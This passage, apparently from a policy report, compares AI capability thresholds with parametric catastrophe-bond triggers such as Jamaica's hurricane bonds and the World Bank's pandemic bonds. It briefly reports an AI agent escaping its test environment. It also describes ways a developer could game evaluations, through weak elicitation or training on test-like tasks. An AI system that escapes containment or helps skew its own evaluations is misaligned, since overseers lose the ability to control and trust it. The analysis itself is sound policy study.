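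This declaration came less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, as Karnofsky's argument would predict, but faster progress could also explain the timing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the leading developers will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The July revision gives that view some support, but the November declaration counts against it, since Anthropic could have revised the definition again.

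### When an announcement helps the developer

The prospectus also put the declaration before investors, who can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk. This gives a company a reason for disclosure that its safety policy lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improving AI as the company's core business plan, which the company says it needs to avoid losing to its rivals. Under that plan, a finding that the safety policy treats as a danger is progress, so investors may welcome it.

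Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case of a dangerous capability that brought its developer some benefits. In April 2026, Anthropic held the model back from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, and offered it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. No threshold in Anthropic's safety policy required this restricted release. Version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to cyber operations two months earlier.

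Anthropic temporarily gave up sales to the general public, but gained wide attention, close ties with the organizations it admitted and a reputation for having a model too capable to release. Those benefits would give any developer a reason to exaggerate. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's claim about the model against public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The announcement was more than marketing, but outsiders could confirm only part of it, and only two months later.

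Warnings about AI in general can serve a company in a similar way. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one fortnight in June 2026, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public. This doesn't make the warnings insincere, but it does mean that a regulator can't assume developers always understate what their models can do. Whether they understate or overstate depends on the declaration's consequences and audience.

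### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a trigger that would burden the company much more than any safeguard would. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical triggering condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

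Someone would have to decide that the rival is safety-conscious, that it is ahead, and that its chance of success exceeds 50%. The charter doesn't say who. If one forecaster puts the chance at 40% and another at 65%, whether the condition is met depends on whom OpenAI asks. Two sides can at least look at the same benchmark score, but no one can observe a probability. Even after the two years are over, a single success or failure wouldn't show which forecaster was right.

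In practice, only OpenAI could invoke the promise. A rival would have trouble suing to enforce it, because the rival isn't a party to the charter and gave nothing in return. Employees or the board could push OpenAI to honor it, but they would be asking a company with tens of billions of dollars from investors to give up its main business because of a forecast. OpenAI could also answer that it is ahead. If its president was right in September 2026 that the company had already reached AGI, no rival can get there first, and the promise can never take effect.

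### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers have avoided some of these problems by measuring how much computation went into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws use parametric triggers, which apply without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous.

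A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For the most common type of language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the European threshold. Training it on 8.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold.

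Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds. The threshold thus determines which developers have to make an argument, as in the "cannot rule out" rule of 2025, except that the developer no longer judges its own case.

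The consequences differ a good deal between the two laws. Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them with fines. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

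The number of training operations is a good measure of how much a developer has spent on a model, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity, but it is a worse measure of what the model can do. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms as an example. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later using a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10^24, which is far below the threshold. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions, which can improve its results considerably. A small model built for biology might be dangerous in that field without coming near 10^25 operations.

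Some ways of avoiding the threshold are ordinary engineering practices, such as training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The EU AI Act counts the computing used to generate such training data, but this is hard to verify if another company made the larger model. A developer can also choose a low estimate of how heavily its chips were used. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run for 30 days at 40% of capacity, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. If the developer estimates 35% instead, the total is 9.1 × 10^24, and the model falls below the European threshold of 10^25. The regulator could settle the question by asking for the chip logs.

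### Who would declare under the proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how much the regulator could demand. Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, from The Next Web, describes the draft and the criticism of it.

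| Proposal | Who would make the finding | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The federal regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator, before release | An advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The federal regulator, with government evaluators inside the companies | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
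| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's call for limits | Not specified | Developers must show safeguards before passing each limit |

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in how they handle unclear evidence. The MONITOR Act blocks a release unless the developer satisfies the regulator, while Anthropic's draft allows it unless the government satisfies a court. This difference could decide most of the cases that matter, since Anthropic itself spent a long time unable to tell whether its models posed a biological weapons risk.

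Anthropic's draft is also weaker than the company's own recommendations. Anthropic writes in its safety policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

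On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed perplexity as the shared measure. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

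Unlike a pass or fail on a benchmark, perplexity changes gradually, so developers could agree on a series of limits and know when they are approaching each one. But a model's perplexity depends on which text it has to predict and whether it saw that text in training. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They did offer the example of OpenAI's restraint in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. OpenAI's own staff had to notice and report the escape. A shared limit would also have to work for a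 developer that doesn't notice such an incident or chooses not to report it.

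## How do parametric triggers work, and what is basis risk?

The computing thresholds in European and Californian law are simple parametric triggers. Insurers and governments have used more elaborate ones for storms and earthquakes since the 1990s, often through catastrophe bonds, and in some cases the measured number did not reflect the actual event.

### How a catastrophe bond holds and releases money

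A catastrophe bond is a loan from investors that doesn't have to be fully repaid if a specified disaster happens. The sponsor, an insurer or other organization that wants protection, usually arranges for a separate company, created only for this purpose, to sell the bonds. The company puts the investors' money into safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The sponsor pays the company a premium, and the investors receive that premium plus the assets' earnings as interest. If no disaster meets the trigger before the bond matures, the investors get their principal back. If one does, the company sells assets to pay the sponsor, and the investors lose some or all of their principal.

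The money is in place before any storm forms, so the sponsor doesn't have to worry that its insurer will fail after a disaster. Most of these companies are based in Bermuda, where the rules let them sell cover only to insurers and a few approved bodies. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You explains that governments therefore have to go through an intermediary, and that in January 2026 Bermuda's regulator proposed a new class of company that could deal with governments directly.

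Jamaica's intermediary is the World Bank, whose main lending arm, IBRD, issues the bond and signs a second contract with the Jamaican government on matching terms. IBRD's *Floating Rate Catastrophe-Linked Capital at Risk Notes* (2021), the prospectus for Jamaica's first bond, describes how the two contracts are linked. If a storm reduces what the Bank owes investors by $60 million, the Bank owes Jamaica $60 million. The Bank neither gains nor loses from the payout, so it has little financial reason to favor either side.

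The World Bank (2026) priced the latest of these bonds, for $200 million, in May. Investors receive a floating market rate, a funding margin of 0.12% and a risk margin of 6.75% a year. The risk margin, which comes to $13.5 million a year, compensates them for bearing the hurricane risk.

After a storm, a calculation agent works out whether the bond pays. For Jamaica's first two bonds, the agent was AIR Worldwide, which had also modeled the risk for investors. Under the 2021 terms, AIR took the storm's position and pressure from a named source and had no duty to check them. Its finding became final unless the Bank received written notice of an obvious error within three business days. Although AIR's work for the Bank could look like a conflict of interest, the terms left it very little to decide, and anyone with the same storm data and map could repeat the calculation.

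### Five kinds of trigger

Two types of trigger fall between those based on the sponsor's own proven losses and those based on a physical measurement. An industry-loss trigger depends on a specialist firm's estimate of what a disaster costs all the insurers in a region. With a modeled-loss trigger, the agent enters the storm's measurements into a computer model that the parties agreed on in advance, and the model estimates the damage. Hybrid triggers combine conditions of different types, such as a minimum wind speed and proof of loss. Madhav and colleagues note that hybrids are less common because they are complex.

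| Trigger | Speed | Cost of running it | Openness to manipulation | Basis risk for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Months or years | High, because investors must study the sponsor's business and assessors must check its claims | The sponsor can take fewer precautions or inflate its claims | Very low |
| Industry loss | Weeks to months, longer if the estimates keep changing | Moderate | Low, unless the sponsor's own claims are a large part of the total | Moderate, because the sponsor's losses may differ from the industry's |
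| Modeled loss | Days or weeks | Moderate, because the parties must agree on a model | Mainly before signing, through the choice of model and the property data in it | Moderate if the model is good |
| Parametric | Days or weeks | Low | Low if no interested party can reach the instruments | High |
| Hybrid | As slow as the slowest condition | High | Lower if a manipulator has to move every condition | Depends on how the conditions combine |

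These rankings describe typical triggers, and a badly designed trigger can do worse than its ranking. For example, the Colorado farmers who covered rain gauges with farm equipment had a parametric policy.

### Basis risk in numbers

A trigger can fire when the event it is meant to detect has not happened, or fail to fire when it has. Basis risk depends on the probabilities of both errors, which depend on how common the event is.

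Suppose an event has a probability of 0.20 in any year. The trigger fires in 80% of the years when the event occurs, and in 5% of the years when it doesn't. The probability that it fires in a given year is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| No event | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

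One payment in five (0.04 of the 0.20 in the first column) goes to someone who suffered no event, and one event in five (0.04 of the 0.20 in the first row) goes unpaid. Comparing how often the trigger fires with how often the event occurs would miss these errors, because the two frequencies are equal. A seller could also truthfully advertise that this trigger is right 92% of the time.

False positives become a bigger problem as the event becomes rarer. If the event had a probability of 0.02 and the trigger kept the same error rates, it would fire with a probability of 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065, and about three in four payments would be undeserved.

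The table treats each year as a yes or no, but real contracts can also pay the wrong amount or pay too late to be useful, a common complaint about the World Bank's pandemic bonds.

### What the buyer gets in return for basis risk

Buyers accept basis risk partly because parametric triggers allow fast payouts, and partly because they reduce moral hazard. If Jamaica enforced a stricter building code, a hurricane would do less damage but its air pressure would be the same, so the government would receive the same payout and keep the savings. With an indemnity policy, the insurer would get much of the benefit, so the government would have less reason to enforce the code.

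Doherty and Richter (2002), in *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance*, studied whether a buyer can benefit from combining two kinds of cover. One pays according to an index, such as wind speed. The other, a gap policy, pays part of the difference between the index payout and the actual loss.

For example, if a storm does $100,000 of damage to a factory, the index cover pays $80,000 and the gap policy pays half of the remaining $20,000, so the owner receives $90,000. Shutters that prevented $10,000 of the damage would not have changed the index payment but would have reduced the gap payment by $5,000, leaving the owner $5,000 better off before the cost of the shutters. An ordinary policy that covers 90% of losses would also have paid $90,000 for the original damage, but the owner would have kept only $1,000 of the $10,000 saved by the shutters. The combination gives the same protection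 in this storm with five times the incentive to prevent damage.

The incentive disappears if the gap policy pays the whole difference, because the owner is then fully insured again. The argument also depends on Doherty and Richter's assumptions that buyers care only about the average and variance of their wealth, and that insurers can't observe the precautions buyers take. The most important assumption for AI is that buyers can't influence the index.

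### Why a careful buyer might want very little

*A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2016) shows that the most cautious people don't buy the most cover when that cover has basis risk. The buyer in Clarke's model dislikes risk, maximizes expected utility and can't negotiate the price. If the index misses a loss, the buyer has no other protection.

A buyer with $150,000 has a 20% chance of losing $100,000 and is considering cover that uses the trigger in the table above. At a fair price, equal to the average payout, $100,000 of cover costs $20,000. The worst outcome without cover leaves the buyer with $50,000. A buyer with cover could pay the premium, suffer the loss and receive nothing, which leaves $30,000. The cover cuts the chance of an uncompensated loss from 20% to 4%, but leaves the buyer $20,000 poorer if one happens. Someone who cared only about the worst case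 would buy no cover. Clarke found that demand can therefore rise as buyers become more cautious, then fall beyond a certain point.

Basis risk matters more when cover costs more than its average payout, as it usually does. Suppose each doubling of this buyer's wealth is equally valuable, so that an extra dollar is worth three times as much at $50,000 as at $150,000. If those values are 3 and 1, a dollar's average value when the trigger fires is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The buyer pays the premium every year, and a dollar's average value over all years is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The buyer should therefore refuse even a small amount of cover if it costs more than 2.6 / 1.4, or about 1.86, times the average payout. With a perfect trigger, the limit would be 3 / 1.4, or about 2.14, times the average payout.

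The answer changes if the buyer cares only about average and variance, as in Doherty and Richter's model. At a fair price, this buyer would cover 75% of the loss and remove about 56% of the variance. The right amount of parametric cover therefore depends on whether the buyer could survive a year when the trigger fails. A government with other disaster funds is in a much better position to do so than a farmer with none.

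### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Jamaica's second bond, which the World Bank (2024) priced in April 2024, provided $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons at a risk margin of 7%. Its designers divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, according to CVF-V20 (2024), a report for a group of countries highly exposed to climate change. Each box had its own threshold for a storm's central pressure, which is generally lower in stronger storms. The bond would pay only if a storm's center entered a box with a central pressure at or below that box's threshold. The payout would start at 30% of the principal and rise to 100% for the strongest storms.

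Two major hurricanes tested the bond within its first 18 months.

| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the center | 15 to 20 nautical miles south of the coast | Across the island |
| Central pressure, in millibars | 959 to 960 near Jamaica | 892 at landfall (real-time estimate), about 921 on leaving |
| Deaths in Jamaica | 4 | 45 |
| Estimated damage in Jamaica | $995 million | $8.8 billion |
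| Payout from the bond | Nothing | $150 million |

The figures for Beryl come from *Hurricane Beryl*, the official record by Beven, Fritz and Alaka (2025). The storm entered two of the boxes, whose thresholds were 950 and 940 millibars, according to *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early analysis from the trade news site Artemis. A neighboring box had a threshold of 960 millibars. If Beryl had gone through that box at 959 millibars, the bond would have paid at least $45 million.

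In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's said the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". That is hard to reconcile with Artemis's thresholds, which Beryl missed by at least nine millibars in the boxes it entered. Artemis's analysis was unofficial, but if it is right, Beryl came closer to triggering the bond by its path than by its pressure.

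The V20 group of vulnerable countries complained that such rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. The World Bank replied that a bond would cost more if it paid out more often. Michael Bennett of the Bank's treasury told Fortune that the bond was meant for rare disasters and that the parameter was its central term, not fine print.

Beryl was a false negative if the trigger was meant to capture any hurricane that does serious damage to Jamaica, but probably not if it was meant to capture only the kind of storm that hits the island every few decades. Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* puts the modeled chance of any payout at 2.34%, or about once in 43 years if this is an annual figure, as is usual for such bonds. That supports the Bank's view of what Jamaica bought. The V20's complaint is stronger as an argument that Jamaica should have bought something else.

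Jamaica also held a policy with CCRIF, a Caribbean insurance pool, that relied on a model of the government's losses. Ten days after Beryl passed, CCRIF (2024) reported that it owed Jamaica $16.6 million. Beryl therefore met the policy's modeled-loss trigger but not the bond's parametric one. This doesn't prove that the modeled-loss trigger was better, because the bond was designed to cover only the rarest and most severe storms.

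Melissa was a much easier case because it crossed Jamaica at a pressure far below the thresholds that Beryl had missed. The government started the calculation process within days. The World Bank (2025) announced on November 7 that AIR had confirmed a full payout, based on the pressure and path reported by the US National Hurricane Center. Jamaica had the money by December, according to You. Investors lost $150 million, after earning about $16 million in risk margin over a year and a half.

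Even a correct trigger left most of the loss uncovered. The $8.8 billion of damage was about 41% of Jamaica's annual economic output, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), and the full payout covered less than 2% of the damage. The amount of coverage Jamaica had bought limited the payout, so changing the trigger could not have increased it.

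Melissa also shows why a contract should specify which version of the data counts. On the day of landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated the central pressure at 892 millibars. The Weather Network's *305 km/h*, published after the Center's final report, gives 897 millibars. The difference didn't change the result for a storm this strong, but it could have in a close case. According to Artemis, older bonds sometimes waited weeks for reanalyzed storm data, while Jamaica's used a file that was available soon after the storm. This gave Jamaica a faster result, at the risk that a later correction to the data would have changed it.

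### The bond of May 2026

The replacement bond has the same 19-box design but more cover and a higher modeled chance of a payout. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives the new figures.

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
| Modeled yearly chance of any payout | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Modeled yearly loss, as a share of principal | 1.5% | 2.48% |
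| Risk margin | 7% | 6.75% |
| Margin divided by modeled loss | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Calculation agent | AIR Worldwide | Moody's RMS |

On these figures, Jamaica got cover that should pay more often at a slightly lower price. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Bank's warning that more frequent payouts cost more, because the bonds sold two years apart and investor demand was strong enough in 2026 for the Bank to increase the size of the deal. A different company modeled the risk for the 2026 bond, so some of the increase from 2.34% to 3.86% may come from the new model and not from easier thresholds.

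The margin was several times the modeled loss in both years, well above the limits of 1.86 and 2.14 in the cautious buyer example. Those limits don't apply here because a disaster that strikes once in decades and could cripple a government's finances is worth insuring at a much higher multiple than one that happens every five years.

The graded payout reduces how much depends on a single reading, but it still jumps at the point where payment begins. Suppose a box pays 30% at 950 millibars and 100% at 910, rising linearly between them. A $200 million bond would pay nothing for a storm at 951 millibars and $60 million for one at 950, then $3.5 million more for each further millibar the pressure drops. An interested party who could change the reading would therefore have by far the most to gain by moving it from 951 to 950.

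### What carries over to AI

No party to Jamaica's bond can change a hurricane's path or pressure, and the National Hurricane Center, which reports the pressure, has no money at stake. An AI developer, by contrast, controls the system being measured and often much of the data about it.

The developer can therefore change the error rates that a calculation of basis risk treats as fixed. In the worked example, the trigger fires for 5% of models that lack the capability. Suppose the developer in the engineer contract trains its model on tasks very similar to the test and raises that rate to 25%. The trigger now fires with a probability of 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.36, and 56% of the payments are undeserved. Under a safety policy, the developer would have a reason to lower the share of capable models that the test detects. If weak elicitation cut that share from 80% to 40%, 60% of capable models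 would not trigger the safeguards. Either change could occur while the test's name, questions and threshold stayed the same.

Jamaica accepts basis risk in return for a trigger based on air pressure, which its government can't influence. A developer can raise or lower a benchmark score, which takes away much of the reason for accepting basis risk. The score may also not match the capability, so a payment that depends on it could have all the basis risk of a parametric trigger and much of the moral hazard of an indemnity trigger. The amount of computing used in training, which outsiders can check, is closer to air pressure but is a poor guide to capability.

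AI also lacks the historical record that makes it possible to price hurricane risk. AIR could test its model of Jamaica's risk against past storms. For a new AI capability, few past cases include both a test result and a reliable finding on whether the system had the capability. An investor in the engineer contract would have to guess the trigger's error rates, and a wrong guess about false positives would matter most while capable systems were still rare.

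A capability contract could reuse other parts of the bond's design with little change. It can name the data source and the version that counts, limit the agent to a calculation that others can repeat, and pay in steps so that less money depends on a single point. The rule that the agent need not check the data is reasonable only because the data come from an outside agency. If the developer supplied the test results, the same rule would make the developer's figures binding after three business days.

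## Why did the World Bank's pandemic bonds pay so late?

In 2017, the World Bank issued catastrophe bonds to insure the world's poorest countries against epidemics. The trigger depended on counts of cases and deaths. The bonds and some related contracts paid $195.84 million for COVID-19, but the calculation agent didn't confirm the payout until mid-April 2020, three and a half months after China reported the outbreak. Much of the delay was written into the contract, under which investors owed nothing during the first 12 weeks of a coronavirus outbreak.

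### A fund for the next Ebola epidemic

The cost of fighting the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa grew much faster than donors could raise money. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. Ritchie and Plant of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, cited these estimates in April 2020.

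The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 so that money would be ready before the next epidemic. Michael Bennett of the Bank argued that the PEF could have released $100 million by July 2014 if it had existed then, according to Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017).

The PEF had two sources of money. The "cash window" held donations, which a steering body could release at its discretion. The "insurance window" could provide up to $425 million from private investors between July 2017 and July 2020, but only if an outbreak met a fixed set of conditions. Of this, $320 million came from bonds and $105 million from swaps, which are contracts where the investor pays after a trigger instead of in advance.

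The World Bank divided the insurance into two classes. The terms below come from the World Bank (2017) and its *Fact Sheet* (2020), and the modeled probabilities come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic flu and coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
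| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Interest on the bonds, above a standard bank lending rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Modeled chance of any payout, at launch | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Largest share that a coronavirus could release | 16.67% | 100% |

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the three years, and the countries the PEF covered paid nothing. Australia, Germany and Japan supported the facility, as did the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that helps the poorest countries. Only IDA countries could benefit, and payouts could go to their governments or to approved organizations such as WHO and UNICEF.

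### The conditions for a coronavirus

COVID-19 had to meet all of the following conditions at once before the insurance window could pay.

| Condition | What the contract required | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 | By late February 2020 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank | By late February |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | About February 27 |
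| Duration | 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak | March 23 |
| Confirmation | Confirmed cases above 20% of all reported cases | Before the growth condition |
| Growth | Growing case numbers, certified by the calculation agent | March 31 |

Class A had a higher death threshold of 2,500, according to Next Finance. The higher threshold made little difference, because WHO had already counted 2,700 deaths by February 25, nearly all of them in China. Two days later, Iran's reported death toll reached 26, making Iran the second country to pass 20.

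The conditions didn't include any declaration by WHO, so the bonds were unaffected when its Director-General declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on January 30.

The wait would have been harder to justify if the designers had used their own flu threshold as a guide. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that the size condition for a flu pandemic was 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. COVID-19 had more than 80,000 confirmed cases by late February.

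### A growth test that few people could repeat

AIR Worldwide, a risk modeling company, calculated growth for one week at a time. It used WHO data from that week and the next, then reported three days later, so confirming growth in even the first possible week took more than two weeks.

Published descriptions of the test differ. The World Bank describes it as exponential growth in the total number of cases. Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* describes it as an acceleration in newly reported cases over 12 weeks. Zhu, in a London School of Economics paper, describes it as a growth rate above zero. Suppose countries report 1,000 new cases one week, 1,100 the next and 1,200 the week after. The outbreak would pass a test for any increase in new cases but fail a strict test for exponential growth, because the weekly increase slows from 10% to about 9%.

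Madhav and colleagues describe this condition as especially controversial because the method and data weren't accessible enough for outsiders to repeat the calculation quickly. Even specialists had to guess at it, unlike the trigger of Jamaica's bond, which outsiders could check. In the spring of 2020, the rating agency DBRS Morningstar predicted in *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* that the outbreak would meet the condition by late May, but it did so about two months earlier.

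The agency's reasoning was sensible. AIR had to look at the IDA countries together with the middle-income countries that borrow from the Bank's main lending arm, including China. New cases in China had fallen sharply after mid-February, which could hide growth in the other countries.

For example, suppose China's new cases fall from 20,000 a week to 1,000 over four weeks, while new cases in the other countries double each week from 1,000 to 16,000. The combined figure falls by 19%, from 21,000 to 17,000, even though weekly new cases outside China are now 16 times as high. AIR's calculation was more complicated, but Artemis suggested that China's decline could explain why the first test failed. China's success in containing the virus may therefore have delayed money for countries that the virus was only beginning to reach.

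### Where the time went

The World Bank set the start of the outbreak at December 31, 2019, the day China informed WHO. The 12 weeks ended on March 23. In its first report, on April 9, the earliest date the terms allowed, AIR found that growth had not met the condition. In its second report, a week later, AIR found that it had, for the week beginning March 31. The World Bank gives both April 16 and April 17 as the date of the second report.

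On April 27, the steering body divided the money among 64 countries. By September 30, all of it had reached the governments and organizations responding to the outbreak.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | December 31 to March 24 | 84 |
| First growth test, which failed | March 24 to April 9 | 16 |
| Second growth test | April 9 to April 16 | 7 |
| Decision on who gets what | April 16 to April 27 | 11 |
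| Transfers | April 27 to September 30 | 156 |
| Total | | 274 |

The failed growth test attracted most of the attention in April, but it delayed the payout by only a week, compared with 12 weeks for the waiting period. Meenan traces the waiting period partly to the growth condition, because early case reports are erratic and 12 weeks may have seemed long enough for them to settle. If so, the designers could not have shortened the wait much without changing how they measured growth.

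The transfers took longer than everything before them. Some countries received their share well before September, so 156 days was the longest wait, not the typical one. The trigger did not cause this delay. Madhav and colleagues think future schemes should shorten this stage and explain in advance how they will divide the money.

The same paper misdates the PHEIC to March 11, the day WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic. This error makes the payout appear to have come about five weeks after the declaration instead of 11.

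Whether mid-April was late also depends on which countries' outbreaks the money was meant for. When COVID-19 met the last condition, the IDA countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. The World Bank could reasonably point out that its money arrived before the pandemic had done most of its damage there. But low counts in countries with few laboratories are weak evidence of a small outbreak, and Meenan notes that the cases came from 59 countries, already a sign of a serious crisis. The PEF was also meant to stop outbreaks while they were small, and by that standard it should have paid in February.

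### Where the $195.84 million came from

Class A could lose at most 16.67% to a coronavirus, while class B could lose everything:

- Class A: 16.67% of $275 million = $45.84 million
- Class B: 100% of $150 million = $150 million
- Total: $195.84 million

Madhav and colleagues attribute the whole payment to class A, but it supplied less than a quarter.

By April 2020, class A bondholders had received about 18% of their principal in interest above the bank lending rate, slightly more than the 16.67% they lost. Class B bondholders had received about 31% but lost all their principal.

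Each country received between $1 million and $15 million, depending on its population, its reported cases and whether the World Bank classed it as fragile or affected by conflict. The average was about $3 million. According to Ritchie and Plant, the Bank had already committed around $10 billion in new money to the same countries by the time the trigger fired. The insurance payout was about 2% of that.

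### Why Ebola in Congo released only cash

The bonds had failed to pay in an earlier epidemic that was much more like the one that inspired them, the Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that lasted from 2018 to 2020. Class B would pay only if the outbreak was growing and had killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country.

The first payment would have been $45 million, according to Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*. The outbreak passed the death threshold for that payment by December 2018. By June 2019, with almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, it had reached the level for a 60% payout, which would have been $90 million from the bonds and swaps together. That month the virus crossed into Uganda, but only four people died there, members of a family who had come from Congo for treatment. Sixteen more deaths in Uganda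 would have met the condition for spread, though not necessarily the one for growth.

Before buying the bonds, investors asked whether bodies carried across a border would count, according to Insurance Journal. A death can be attributed to the country where the person caught the disease, fell ill or died, so a contract that depends on 20 deaths per country needs to specify which.

Madhav and colleagues argue that the critics were wrong to blame the trigger, because the PEF was meant for epidemics that spread across several countries, and the Ebola epidemic in Congo barely did. They think the debate should have been about whether such epidemics were the right thing to insure. I think they are right that the trigger wasn't at fault, but this does little to defend the PEF. Congo's government and its partners had good reason to keep Ebola from spreading to Uganda. Because they succeeded, they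 didn't receive a payout that would have helped them end an epidemic that had killed more than 1,800 people by August 2019.

The cash window did pay, providing $11.4 million for a separate, smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. The 2019 payment was slightly more than the first insurance payment would have been, and a little over half of the $90 million. Congo had to request the money and submit a plan for using it, but the steering body didn't have to wait for a set number of deaths in another country. Once it approved a request, the money arrived within days.

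This flexibility had two drawbacks: donors had to put up the full amount themselves, and a country couldn't know in advance whether the steering body would agree.

### Whether the insurance was worth buying

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist who coordinated its work on pandemic flu, was the scheme's most persistent critic. In her *Nature* article *Pandemic bonds* (Jonas, 2019), she argued that the money should go to disease surveillance and to veterinary and public health services, where World Bank analyses had found returns of 25% to 88% a year. She also wrote that making the bonds attractive to investors had meant "designing them to reduce the probability of payout" (quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). Lawrence Summers, once the Bank's chief economist, called the PEF "an embarrassing mistake" and blamed governments that wanted an initiative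 to announce and officials who liked the sound of private sector involvement. Brim and Wenham criticized the complexity of the trigger in 2019, after the bonds had failed to pay out for Ebola.

Mukesh Chawla, who coordinated the PEF for the World Bank, defended it in BusinessLIVE's *Complex triggering mechanism of ‘Ebola bonds’ slows ability to stem outbreak* (2019) as a way to fill the gap between an initial outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid. Meenan thought the design was meticulous but too ambitious for a first attempt. Madhav and colleagues accept that the trigger was too complex and hard to verify. To the complaint that the payout was too small, they reply that no existing fund could have covered the cost of COVID-19. They argue that critics should instead ask whether the PEF added to the money already available.

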